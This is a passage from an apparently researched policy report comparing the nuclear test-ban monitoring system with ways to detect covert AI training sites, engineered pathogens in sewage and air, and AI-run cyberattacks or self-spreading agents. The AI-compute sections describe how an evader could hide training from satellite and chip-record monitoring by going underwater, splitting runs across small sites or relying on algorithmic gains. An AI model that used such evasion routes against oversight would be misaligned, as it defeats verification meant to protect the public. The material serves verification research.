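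Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity, because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch's figures imply about 850 watts per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 in Memphis, but nearly 1,270 at New Carlisle. Epoch therefore checks its results against permits, company statements and records of who has bought which chips. Six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. Permits are less useful in countries that do not publish them, which may include those that other treaty members most want to watch.

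Satellite images can also show that a company's claims are wrong. In April 2025, the developer of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished on 3 April and that the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August.

At the original Colossus site in Memphis, the AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Observation from above found this breach, but the opponents who commissioned the flight already knew where to look, and nobody had tried to disguise the turbines.

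### Buildings that look the same

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how a data centre's appearance and electricity use change with its size. The counts in the table come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who reported a 70 per cent confidence interval for their figure on sites above 10 megawatts.

| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large | Other places with similar equipment or demand |
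|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335–1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, large hospitals |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between the other two estimates | Hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 | Millions of medium-sized businesses |

These counts are probably too low. Pilz and Heim lacked data on many Chinese sites and on data centres that companies run for their own use, and the industry has grown quickly since 2023.

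A 10-megawatt site stands out mainly because it has so much cooling equipment for such a small building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. But the country has nearly six million commercial buildings, so well over 100,000 of the smaller ones have a tower. Analysts therefore have to distinguish the tall rows of towers at a data centre from the smaller units on many ordinary roofs.

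Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them. They base the limit on one experiment, Joshua Clymer's test of a program for finding data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and governments with sharper images may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger would be difficult to hide.

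Electricity records are of limited help in finding AI data centres, partly because cryptocurrency mines can have similar demand. American officials have identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Looking for smaller sites would also mean examining many more customers' records. A threshold of 100 kilowatts would include millions of ordinary businesses and turn the search into a form of mass monitoring.

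Data centres are easier to monitor than seismic events in one respect, because they stay in place. The IDC has new events to process every day, whereas inspectors could visit a suspicious building, rule it out and move on. A team visiting ten sites a week could inspect 1,325 in about two and a half years. It would have to return, though, because an owner could later fill a harmless data centre with AI chips without changing the outside much.

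### Data centres on the sea bed

An underwater data centre would be hidden from satellites, and cold seawater would carry away its heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a large model on the seabed with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Small underwater data centres already exist. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, and they failed at about an eighth of the rate of servers on land. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan. But Microsoft's cylinder drew only 240 kilowatts, while a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts, or 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each. Teague and colleagues found no independently verified 2-megawatt capsule on the sea bed.

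Existing submarine cables can carry enough electricity for a data centre on the sea bed, so the main obstacle would be repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land can reseat a cable or clean a connector in minutes. On the sea bed, the operator would need a lot of spare equipment or a way to make repairs under water. Teague and colleagues think that a rich state could manage this, but only if it cared more about secrecy than about cost and speed.

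Whether a satellite could detect the warmth depends mainly on how the water moves. Teague and colleagues estimate the rise in temperature as

Δ*T* = *P* / (*cvwd*),

where *P* is the heat released per second, *c* is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, *v* is the speed of the current, *w* is the width of the cluster and *d* is the depth over which the water mixes. In a calm lake, 150 megawatts could warm the surface by 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes. Most open coasts have stronger currents, which would keep the warming within the sea's natural variation.

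Sound is slightly more promising. Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and the whole cluster might produce 127 to 147 decibels underwater, measured at one metre. In shallow water the sound loses roughly 15 log10(*r*) decibels over *r* metres, so a 137-decibel hum would fall to about 75 decibels, the limit of detection, after 14 km. Teague and colleagues give a working range of 5 to 20 km, so the listener would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters.

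IMS hydrophones would probably be of little use for detecting underwater data centres. Existing centres are no more than about 36 metres down, far above the deep sound channel, and sound in such shallow water loses energy by repeatedly striking the sea bed. A hum at 100 or 120 hertz would also be weak evidence of a data centre, since ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations make the same sound. Monitors would probably need sonar images of the sea bed to be sure.

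The best chance of detecting an undersea data centre comes during construction. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables it would need. Satellites can track these ships and monitor the shipyards that can build large pressure vessels. This would not help if a state had finished the work before monitoring began, although frequent repairs might still bring ships back to the same spot. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building than under the sea.

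### Heat does not show what the computers are doing

A data centre emits nothing comparable to radioxenon that would reveal what is happening inside. SatVu's thermal image of a bitcoin mining company's site in Texas shows that the machines were busy, but a similar image of an AI data centre would not show whether it was training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

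Data traffic is not much help either. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange results. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the site's internal network. The operator needs to send relatively little over outside connections, and can cut them altogether during training.

More detailed measurements of the chips' power use may help to distinguish training from other work. But monitors would need access to the site to take them, and Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to check most rules on their own. To find out which model a company had trained, inspectors might rerun part of the work it had declared and see whether the results matched. This would raise the same conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets that limits nuclear inspections.

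AI companies rent much of their computing capacity from firms such as Amazon and Oracle, and Epoch often cannot tell who is using a site or how much of it they use. The location of a data centre may identify only the firm that rents it out, whereas the location of a nuclear explosion on land usually points to a government.

### Better algorithms shrink the signature

A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, so the IMS does not have to become more sensitive each year to detect the same explosion. But the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as researchers find better ways to train models.

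*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If a training run needs 100 megawatts now, an equally capable model would need 100 ÷ 6², or about 3 megawatts, two years later, if trained for as long on the same chips. Scher and Thiergart use an older estimate of a threefold yearly gain. They also cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year as the year before. The table shows how these rates would reduce the power needed for the same result.

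| Yearly improvement | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 3-fold | 100 MW | 33 MW | 11 MW | 3.7 MW |
| Algorithms 6-fold | 100 MW | 17 MW | 2.8 MW | 0.5 MW |
| Algorithms 6-fold, chips 1.6-fold | 100 MW | 10 MW | 1.1 MW | 0.1 MW |

Even without better chips, the run falls below the 10-megawatt limit for satellites after about 15 months with a sixfold gain, or just over two years with a threefold gain. These are extrapolations, and they assume that the evader knows the latest methods, which companies often keep secret. But the evader could reduce the power further by accepting a longer run.

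Recent models show how little computing a leading developer may need. According to Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Outside estimates of the training operations used have typically been too high.

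A site with 10,000 H100 chips could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about five months, if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed for the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training. So a data centre just large enough for satellites to detect reliably could have trained some of the best models of 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The same site would reach the lowest limit in a day and a half and the highest in four years.

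A developer can also divide the work between sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 chips spread over 20 data centres, each needing about 6 megawatts. They expect this to become practical at a cost a government could accept, perhaps 30 per cent more than training in one place. Testers cannot divide a nuclear explosion in this way, because twenty explosions of 50 tonnes would not give weapon designers the same information as one of a kiloton.

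### Large sites and chip records

These trends do not mean that large data centres will disappear. The companies with the most chips can also use better algorithms to train still more capable models. Anthropic still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because developers run many experiments before they train a model for release. Serving millions of users also takes a great deal of computing power. An agreement that required safety tests for the most advanced and widely used models could therefore focus on large sites, which satellites would help to find.

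Satellites are less suited to enforcing a permanent ban on a particular capability. Someone trying to break such a ban would only have to reach a fixed level of capability, which becomes cheaper every year, rather than keep up with the leading companies. Even small-scale use might do harm. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and acknowledge that an advanced model may be dangerous without running on that scale.

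As the necessary site becomes smaller, more people can afford one. Epoch estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, 100 megawatts costs $3.8 billion, an amount only governments and large companies can easily spend. The 2.8 megawatts in the table would cost about $106 million, which many more companies and some individuals could afford. Nuclear tests are easy to attribute because there are few suspects, but there would be many more for a data centre this small.

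Records of chips could fill some of the gaps. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips. Monitors could count new chips at these few places and track them to their buyers. This method resembles the IAEA's accounting of uranium and plutonium more than it resembles the IMS, and it would work equally well for small and large data centres.

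Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's finding that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counted belonged to identifiable companies. They think further research could trace many of the others but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but the limit is high, because a million chips would be enough for 100 sites of 10 megawatts if each were equivalent to an H100.

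Chip records are also useful only while advanced AI depends on specialised chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers might eventually train models by linking many gaming computers' graphics chips. Monitors would then have to track equipment in people's homes, so they could no longer claim to be watching only industrial sites.

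## Models, pilots and deployed systems: detecting engineered pathogens in air and sewage

A laboratory that could make a dangerous virus uses little electricity and looks much like any other, so the methods for finding data centres are of little use for finding it. Researchers who want to detect engineered pathogens without watching individual people mostly look for the pathogen itself, in air or sewage, after somebody has released it.

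Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, that capabilities once limited to state weapons programmes are spreading to other actors, partly because of AI. General-purpose AI models supply biological knowledge, and specialised ones help to design biological molecules. Automated "cloud labs" run experiments that customers design online, which reduces the need for practical skill. SecureBio, an American non-profit that assesses AI models for biological risks, published an analysis in April 2025 titled *AIs Can Provide Expert-Level Virology Assistance*.

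### A test ban for pandemic research

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and co-founder of SecureBio, has tried to apply the idea of a nuclear test ban to biology. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to assemble a virus from published instructions, but he thought they did not know which viruses could start a new pandemic. A few kinds of laboratory experiment can supply that knowledge. Esvelt compares these experiments to nuclear tests because, until someone has done them, nobody will believe that a particular virus could kill millions.

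Esvelt therefore proposes a treaty that would forbid these experiments worldwide. He argues that it would not delay vaccines or drugs, because developing them does not require the experiments. Some scientists want to identify dangerous animal viruses to stop them from reaching humans. Esvelt replies that nature contains far more such viruses than will ever cause a pandemic, so identifying one will seldom prevent a pandemic. He calculates that if each identified virus had a 1 per cent chance per year of deliberate release, the research would kill a hundred people for every one it might save. This conclusion depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure, which is a guess based on a few historical cases, such as the trained virologist who joined the Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan.

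The comparison with the nuclear test ban is loose, because laboratory work emits no signal that a foreign station could detect. Esvelt acknowledges the difference, writing that nuclear tests have an "unfalsifiable seismological signature", whereas anyone can fake the results of a virus experiment. The contrast is real, although his phrase overstates the reliability of seismic evidence for very small explosions, as the dispute over Lop Nor shows.

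Esvelt uses this contrast to argue that his treaty would need less verification. If nobody believes a terrorist's unverified data, the treaty has to restrain only reputable scientists, who publish under their own names and depend on grants and journals. Funders and editors could enforce much of the treaty without sensors. But they would not find a government running the experiments in secret for its own use, which is the kind of violation the IMS exists to detect.

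Esvelt's plan uses sensors after a pathogen has begun to spread. Any agent capable of causing a pandemic carries DNA or RNA and has to multiply, so Esvelt proposes a "nucleic acid observatory" that would read all the genetic material in sewage or air filters at travel hubs and look for sequences whose abundance grows exponentially. He says neither natural pandemics nor adversaries could evade such a system. He estimated that covering all 328 US ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year. A basic worldwide version might cost tens of millions, less than the CTBTO spends.

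Esvelt recommends surveillance of individuals in addition to the observatory. He wants intelligence agencies to identify extremist groups that would welcome mass deaths and monitor their links to people with the relevant laboratory skills, at least until the world can reliably detect and contain an outbreak. This would affect far fewer people than Bostrom's Panopticon.

### From sewage to an alert

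Most sewage monitoring relies on PCR, which copies a chosen genetic sequence until there is enough of it to measure. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but the laboratory has to decide beforehand which organisms to look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample without the laboratory having to choose targets. The Center for Health Security's *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (2026) notes that this method could detect novel organisms, including engineered ones.

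At a treatment plant, an automatic sampler typically collects small amounts of incoming sewage over 24 hours and pools them. Technicians filter the sample, concentrate the viruses and extract the DNA or RNA. A sequencing machine then reads up to billions of short fragments. Each result, called a read, is a string of letters representing the fragment's chemical units. Software discards duplicates and poor-quality reads and compares the rest with the genomes of known organisms. A virus's relative abundance is the share of all reads that come from it.

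The software must then flag the sequences that deserve attention. Much of the work on this comes from the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which is now part of SecureBio and called SecureBio Detection. SecureBio says it began in 2021 as a project in an MIT research group. Bradshaw's *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth biothreats* describes two approaches.

Static detection examines the sequence itself and may flag a read because it resembles a known dangerous virus or shows signs of genetic engineering. A single sample can be enough, but the designers have to assume what a threat will look like. Dynamic detection counts how often each sequence appears from week to week and flags those that are new or becoming more common, as Esvelt suggests. It assumes much less about the pathogen, but it needs a long and expensive series of samples. It is also more likely to raise false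 alarms, because the population using the sewers and the microbes living in them change over time.

The Nucleic Acid Observatory has tested a static method on real sewage. *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses* reports that a program searching for signs of engineering raised 14 alerts from 35 billion pairs of reads (machines often read each fragment from both ends). People could quickly dismiss 13 of them as false. The other was an engineered sequence derived from HIV, of a kind scientists already knew about. Laboratories commonly use modified parts of HIV to carry genes into cells, so a correct alert does not necessarily indicate an attack.

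Even a false-alert rate of one in 2.7 billion read pairs creates work when the volume of data is so large. A trillion read pairs would produce about 370 false alerts. SecureBio (2026) reported in March that flagged reads had threatened to overwhelm its human reviewers. AI models now check the flagged reads first and handle the clear-cut cases, which has reduced the human workload by about 80 per cent.

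### How many people must be infected first

The number of reads that a laboratory can expect from a pathogen is

*R* = *N* × *p* × *b*,

where *N* is the total number of reads, *p* is the share of people infected in the past week, and *b* is the pathogen's relative abundance per infection. To find *b*, researchers measure the relative abundance of a known virus in sewage and divide it by the share of local people who had caught it.

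*Sequencing Swabs*, an article from the Nucleic Acid Observatory, reports that about one read in 10 million came from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, in a week when 1 per cent of people caught it. That makes *b* equal to 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.01, or 10⁻⁵. If a laboratory reads a billion fragments in a week when 0.1 per cent of people catch the virus, it can expect 10⁹ × 0.001 × 10⁻⁵ = 10 reads from the virus.

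This value varies widely between places and laboratories. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data from four earlier studies with estimates of how many people had each of 11 viruses at the time. At a weekly infection rate of 1 per cent, the relative abundance of SARS-CoV-2 ranged from 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, a 600-fold difference. The table shows how many reads to expect from a sample of a billion.

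| People infected that week | Lowest abundance | Value from *Sequencing Swabs* | Highest abundance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 100 | 240 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 10 | 24 |
| 0.01% | 0.004 | 1 | 2.4 |

If a laboratory expects one read on average and reads turn up at random, it will find none about 37 per cent of the time. A single read may also be an error or contamination, so a cautious laboratory would wait for more.

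Grimm and colleagues mostly assumed that a detection requires 100 reads in total since the outbreak began. If a laboratory produces the same number of reads every week, the total from the pathogen depends on the cumulative share of people infected, *c*. The number of reads needed each week to reach a threshold *T* is therefore

*N* = *T* / (*c* × *b*).

At the highest abundance for SARS-CoV-2, detecting the virus by the time 1 per cent of people have been infected requires 100 ÷ (0.01 × 2.4 × 10⁻⁵), or about 420 million, reads a week. At the lowest abundance, it requires about 260 billion.

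The formula also gives the share of people who would be infected before a laboratory with a fixed sequencing capacity reached the threshold. At a billion reads a week, that share would be 0.4 per cent in the best case and 1 per cent with the value from *Sequencing Swabs*, or 4,000 to 10,000 people in a city of a million. In the worst case, the laboratory would collect only 38 reads even if everyone caught the virus.

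The next table gives the estimated cost of monitoring one site for a year. The ranges come from differences between the source studies.

| Pathogen and method | Detection at 1% infected | Detection at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,000–141,000 | $141,000–5.9 million |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | $144,000–11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, enriched | $69,000–101,000 | $69,000–287,000 |

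Norovirus is cheaper to detect because it infects the gut and people shed large amounts of it into sewage. Enrichment means adding molecular probes that capture chosen viruses before sequencing. This makes a SARS-CoV-2-like virus much cheaper to find, but only because the probes already match it. Enrichment may not help detect an unfamiliar virus, and may even make it harder to find.

These figures make Esvelt's budget look optimistic. A billion dollars shared between 328 ports is about $3 million each. Grimm and colleagues based their cost estimates on three studies, and $3 million would be enough to detect a SARS-CoV-2-like virus with 0.01 per cent of people infected only under the most favourable of the three. But sequencing prices are falling quickly. In April 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory was paying less than $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of its estimate two years earlier.

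The estimates for respiratory viruses other than SARS-CoV-2 are weak. Influenza, for instance, was so scarce in the untargeted data that the researchers could often give only an upper limit for its abundance. No one can measure *b* for a pathogen that does not exist yet, so planners have to assume it will behave like a known one.

### Aeroplanes and nasal swabs

Sampling in a better place can reduce the cost as much as cheaper sequencing can. Most of the genetic material in city sewage comes from bacteria, including many that grow in the pipes. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) puts the share from human viruses at about one in 10,000 sequences. Waste from aircraft toilets spends little time in pipes and contains disinfectant, so it picks up fewer sewer bacteria.

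Researchers collected pooled aircraft waste at Boston's Logan airport in late 2023 and compared it with sewage from a nearby treatment plant. Human viruses were typically 13 times more abundant in the aircraft waste, though the increase ranged from about 5.5-fold to 120-fold across groups of viruses. McLaren estimates that if one person in 1,000 has SARS-CoV-2, the sequencing needed to detect it costs about $1,000 for city sewage and $75 for aircraft waste. The comparison used only four days of samples from one airport. Aircraft waste also comes from far fewer people, so it may contain no trace of an infection that is still rare.

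By sampling incoming flights at airports, a government can also learn about an outbreak abroad even if the country where it began does not report it, much as foreign seismic stations can detect a nuclear test.

Nasal swabs are an alternative to sewage sampling. SecureBio's *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* models a programme that collects swabs in public places and sequences them together. For a virus like SARS-CoV-2, such a programme could be 10 to 100 times as sensitive as sewage monitoring. But somebody has to collect each swab, so the cost rises steeply with the number of people covered. Swabbing also requires people's consent, and Bradshaw expects approval to be harder to obtain when researchers handle identifiable medical information.

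Untargeted sequencing also reads human DNA, and McLaren found that human sequences, too, were more abundant in aircraft waste. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider the privacy risk low when a sample combines waste from a whole community, but higher when it comes from a single building, prison or ship. They recommend removing human material before sequencing where possible, deleting any human reads afterwards, and barring police, immigration authorities, employers and insurers from using the data unless a law explicitly allows it.

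### What the pilots have found

The largest American pilot is CASPER, a network of universities, laboratories and treatment plants that includes SecureBio. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,206 samples collected from 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. The sites serve 13 million people, about 4 per cent of the US population. The laboratories produced about a billion read pairs per sample. The sequencing results followed the same trends as PCR tests and clinical data for SARS-CoV-2, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of chest infections.

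At a single site, sewage sequencing follows these trends only roughly. A review on PREreview, a website for comments on new research, describes an 18-month study of 78 weekly samples in which PCR measurements accounted for only 42 to 47 per cent of the variation in SARS-CoV-2 reads. The same study detected H5N1 bird flu between March and May 2024, although the sequencing was not designed to look for it. The virus was then spreading among American dairy cattle, so it could have reached the sewers in discarded milk rather than from infected people.

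In March 2026 SecureBio reported that CASPER had detected a single measles case in an area with more than a million people. By then it had detected measles 21 times. If measles were as hard to detect as SARS-CoV-2, with *b* at 10⁻⁵, one infected person in a million would be expected to yield only 0.01 reads from a billion. Either people with measles shed far more virus into sewage than people with SARS-CoV-2, or some of the detections were lucky. SecureBio notes that it can't state the method's sensitivity without counting the outbreaks it missed. Seismologists have the same difficulty with secret nuclear tests, but epidemiologists can at least compare their results with patients' records.

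Sequencing can identify a virus much more precisely than a seismic wave can identify an explosion. In November 2025 the network found mumps virus downstream of an international airport. Its sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so the source was probably a recently vaccinated traveller. A later sample contained wild mumps virus that exactly matched a known type. Analysts therefore had good evidence that only the earlier signal was harmless.

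Speed is a greater weakness. The network's best time from collecting a sample to notifying a public health partner was seven days, and most samples took longer. SecureBio thinks it could cut this to five days, and perhaps to three with a large investment. It had also collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston and identified many cold and flu viruses in them. These pilots show that the method can find known viruses in practice. Since no engineered pandemic has occurred, they provide no direct evidence that the method would recognise one in time.

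Trial releases could narrow this gap. *Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens* (Kohle, Petersen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers flushed about 10 trillion harmless bacteria down a toilet in an area of 36,000 people. They sampled the sewage arriving at the treatment plant for seven hours and repeated the release a week later. In 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory was considering similar tests, first with artificial sequences hidden in its data and then with real but harmless engineered particles. Blind tests of this kind would be especially useful because SecureBio, which promotes sewage sequencing, also produced much of the evidence for it.

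### BioWatch

The United States has used air sensors to detect biological attacks since 2003, through a programme called BioWatch. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues count about 600 collectors in more than 30 areas, mostly outdoors. Each draws air through a filter, which workers take to a laboratory for PCR tests that can detect a short list of known agents. After a collector captures an agent, it takes 12 to 36 hours to decide whether the public is in danger.

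BioWatch is more like the IMS than sewage sequencing is. It has sensors at fixed places to detect a few kinds of event, and its operators expect to find none. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2015 that the system had produced about 150 positive results between 2003 and 2014. None came from an attack. Officials objected to calling the results false alarms, because the tests had mostly detected real genetic material from bacteria that live naturally in the environment, or from their close relatives. But a positive result did not show whether there had been an attack, which a mayor would need to know when deciding whether to close a railway station.

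If 600 collectors each took one sample a day for 12 years, they would have taken about 2.6 million samples, of which about one in 17,500 raised an alarm. Real attacks, like nuclear tests among earthquakes, are so rare that even at this low rate every alarm was a false lead. Local officials who have seen several harmless alarms may also react more slowly to the next one.

The Department of Homeland Security, which runs BioWatch, tried to replace the filters with machines that would test the air automatically within about six hours. It cancelled that plan in 2014, after an estimate put the lifetime cost at $5.8 billion. In 2015, the GAO recommended that the department establish what the existing system could reliably detect before paying for upgrades. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite two reviews from 2021, in which the GAO found that the department was again exploring replacements and the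 department's inspector general reported continuing problems with both detection and response. BioWatch was still running in August 2026.

The system played no part in detecting COVID-19. Its designers had prepared for a cloud of a known agent over a city, but SARS-CoV-2 was a new virus that spread from person to person, often indoors. The IMS has avoided this problem because physics limits how a nuclear explosion can behave. A new pathogen can differ from earlier ones in its genes, its symptoms and the way it spreads, so a network built around past threats can become obsolete even if its equipment works.

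### How an outbreak differs from a nuclear test

An outbreak's signal grows over time, whereas a nuclear explosion's is strongest at the start. An outbreak may begin with one infected person and leave almost no trace in a city's sewage. SecureBio's swab model uses a doubling time of three days, like that of the original COVID-19 virus. At that rate, an outbreak takes about 20 days to grow from 0.01 to 1 per cent of the population. A weak sensor will therefore probably detect a pandemic eventually, whereas a seismic network that misses a small test may never get another chance to detect it. However, more people are infected with each day that detection is delayed.

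The background is also far more varied than the earthquakes and mining blasts that the IDC sorts through. One sewage sample contains genetic material from people, their food, their pets, rats, plants and bacteria, many of which are new to science. Analysts can easily pick out known viruses by their exact sequences. For an unknown organism they have no sequence to match, and they have to decide whether it is dangerous or just one of the many harmless microbes that nobody has catalogued.

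Detecting an engineered pathogen reveals little about who was responsible. Esvelt's estimate of 30,000 capable people implies far more suspects than there would be for a nuclear test, and a positive sample from an airport shows only that an infected person passed through. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the US government to develop better tools for telling whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. They recommend making FELIX, an intelligence research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering, a permanent service. Even if such tools proved that someone had engineered a virus, investigators would probably need witnesses, purchase records or intercepted messages to identify that person.

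The risk of exposure also deters biological attacks less than it deters nuclear tests. Esvelt distinguishes states and extremists who want to threaten others from "zealots" who want mass death. Only the belief that an attack would fail would deter the zealots, so a sensor's value depends almost entirely on what people can do after the alarm.

### After the alarm

If infections double every three days, they multiply fivefold in the seven days SecureBio needed for its fastest notification. An outbreak that had reached 1 per cent of a city when the sampler ran would be near 5 per cent by the time officials heard of it. If the delay were cut to three days, infections would only double. Better sensitivity also helps, but its benefit disappears if samples wait in a queue.

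Officials also need to be able to act on a warning. Chinese scientists shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genomes on 10 January 2020, so American laboratories knew what to look for before the country confirmed its first case. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that the government's test gave invalid results because of contamination during manufacturing, and that its rules prevented other laboratories from using their own tests on patients until late February. South Korea found its first case on the same day as the United States, but it had emergency rules ready and was running about 20,000 tests a day by mid-February. A better sensor would not have prevented the American delay, which was caused by regulations.

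Vaccines are too slow to be the main response. Esvelt notes that governments hope to have one within 100 days of sequencing a new virus, but the omicron variant infected about a quarter of the US population in that time. He prioritises defences that work against almost any respiratory pathogen, such as good respirators for essential workers and lamps that kill microbes in the air. Governments would have to buy these before an outbreak, and people would start wearing the respirators when the alarm sounded.

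Bradshaw doubts that sewage monitoring would find a stealthy pathogen early enough to stop it completely. But he thinks detecting it after it had infected one person in 1,000, or even one in 100, would be very valuable if it would otherwise go unnoticed. A virus could most plausibly go unnoticed if it spread widely before causing symptoms, as HIV did. If a virus quickly filled hospitals, doctors might raise the alarm first.

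The United States already has a large sewage monitoring network to build on. The National Wastewater Surveillance System received about $500 million between 2021 and 2024, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues give its coverage as 42 per cent of the population in one passage and 47 per cent in another. During the pandemic, studies found SARS-CoV-2 in sewage four to seven days before clinical cases rose. But the system mainly uses PCR to test for known pathogens. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* reports more than 86,000 samples from 2023 and 2024 at sites that also sequenced SARS-CoV-2. The sequencing helped to track variants of the virus but was not used to search for unknown organisms.

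The Belfer Center report finds that the United States has no agreed standard for how many people monitoring should cover or how quickly it should detect an outbreak. No system combines data from sewage, hospitals and laboratories in real time. Public health officials seldom see intelligence about biological threats, and intelligence analysts seldom use current health data. Funding comes during emergencies and runs out afterwards. The report recommends untargeted sequencing at every US wastewater site within five years, next-day sequencing of priority samples at sites covering 80 per cent of the population, and a trust fund to pay for monitoring between crises.

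Sherwood-Randall and colleagues believe the necessary tools exist and the remaining problems mostly concern money and organisation. Estimates from Grimm and colleagues suggest the situation is less simple, because the cost of detecting the same virus can differ several hundredfold between sites and laboratory methods. A government that bought sequencing for every treatment plant now would be paying for some sites that could hardly detect a respiratory virus. It would do better to measure each site's sensitivity first, as seismologists do for their stations.

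International cooperation is even less developed. Governments must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency, but nobody can force them to. SARS-CoV-2 had probably been circulating in Wuhan for weeks before China reported it on 31 December 2019. The test-ban treaty gives governments equal access to IMS data, but no agreement does the same for sewage data. Governments can share genetic sequences through the GISAID database, as China did in January 2020, but each decides what to submit and when.

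## Internet sensors: detecting AI-run cyberattacks and self-spreading agents

The nearest equivalents of environmental sensors for detecting AI-run cyberattacks are network telescopes, which record traffic sent to unused internet addresses, and honeypots, which are decoy machines that only an intruder has reason to connect to. AI-run cyberattacks produce no blast or gas and need no large building of their own. The model may run on computers that also do ordinary work, and the attacks reach their victims mixed with other internet traffic.

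Seismic stations also record earthquakes and mining blasts, so the IMS relies on physics and analysis to distinguish them from nuclear explosions. Internet sensors can instead be placed where there is almost no legitimate activity, such as at an unused address or on a server that does no work. Any traffic that arrives there is suspicious even before anyone analyses it, and the operator can detect it without reading ordinary people's traffic.

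### Traffic to unused addresses

CAIDA, a research centre at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), runs a large network telescope. IPv4, the older and still common internet address system, has about 4.3 billion addresses. According to CAIDA's *A Real-time Lens into Dark Address Space of the Internet*, the telescope originally covered one in 256 of these, or about 16.8 million. It now uses two smaller blocks with about 12.6 million addresses, or one in 341.

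CAIDA's *Historical and Near-Real-Time UCSD Network Telescope Traffic Dataset* lists several sources of the traffic that reaches the telescope: people mistyping addresses, attackers scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, and malicious programs trying to spread. It also lists side effects of attacks elsewhere. If an attacker floods a website with requests that carry forged return addresses, the site replies to those addresses, and some of the replies reach the telescope.

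A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Many worms have found their victims by trying addresses at random. If a telescope covers a share *p* of all addresses, the chance that it records at least one of *n* random probes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

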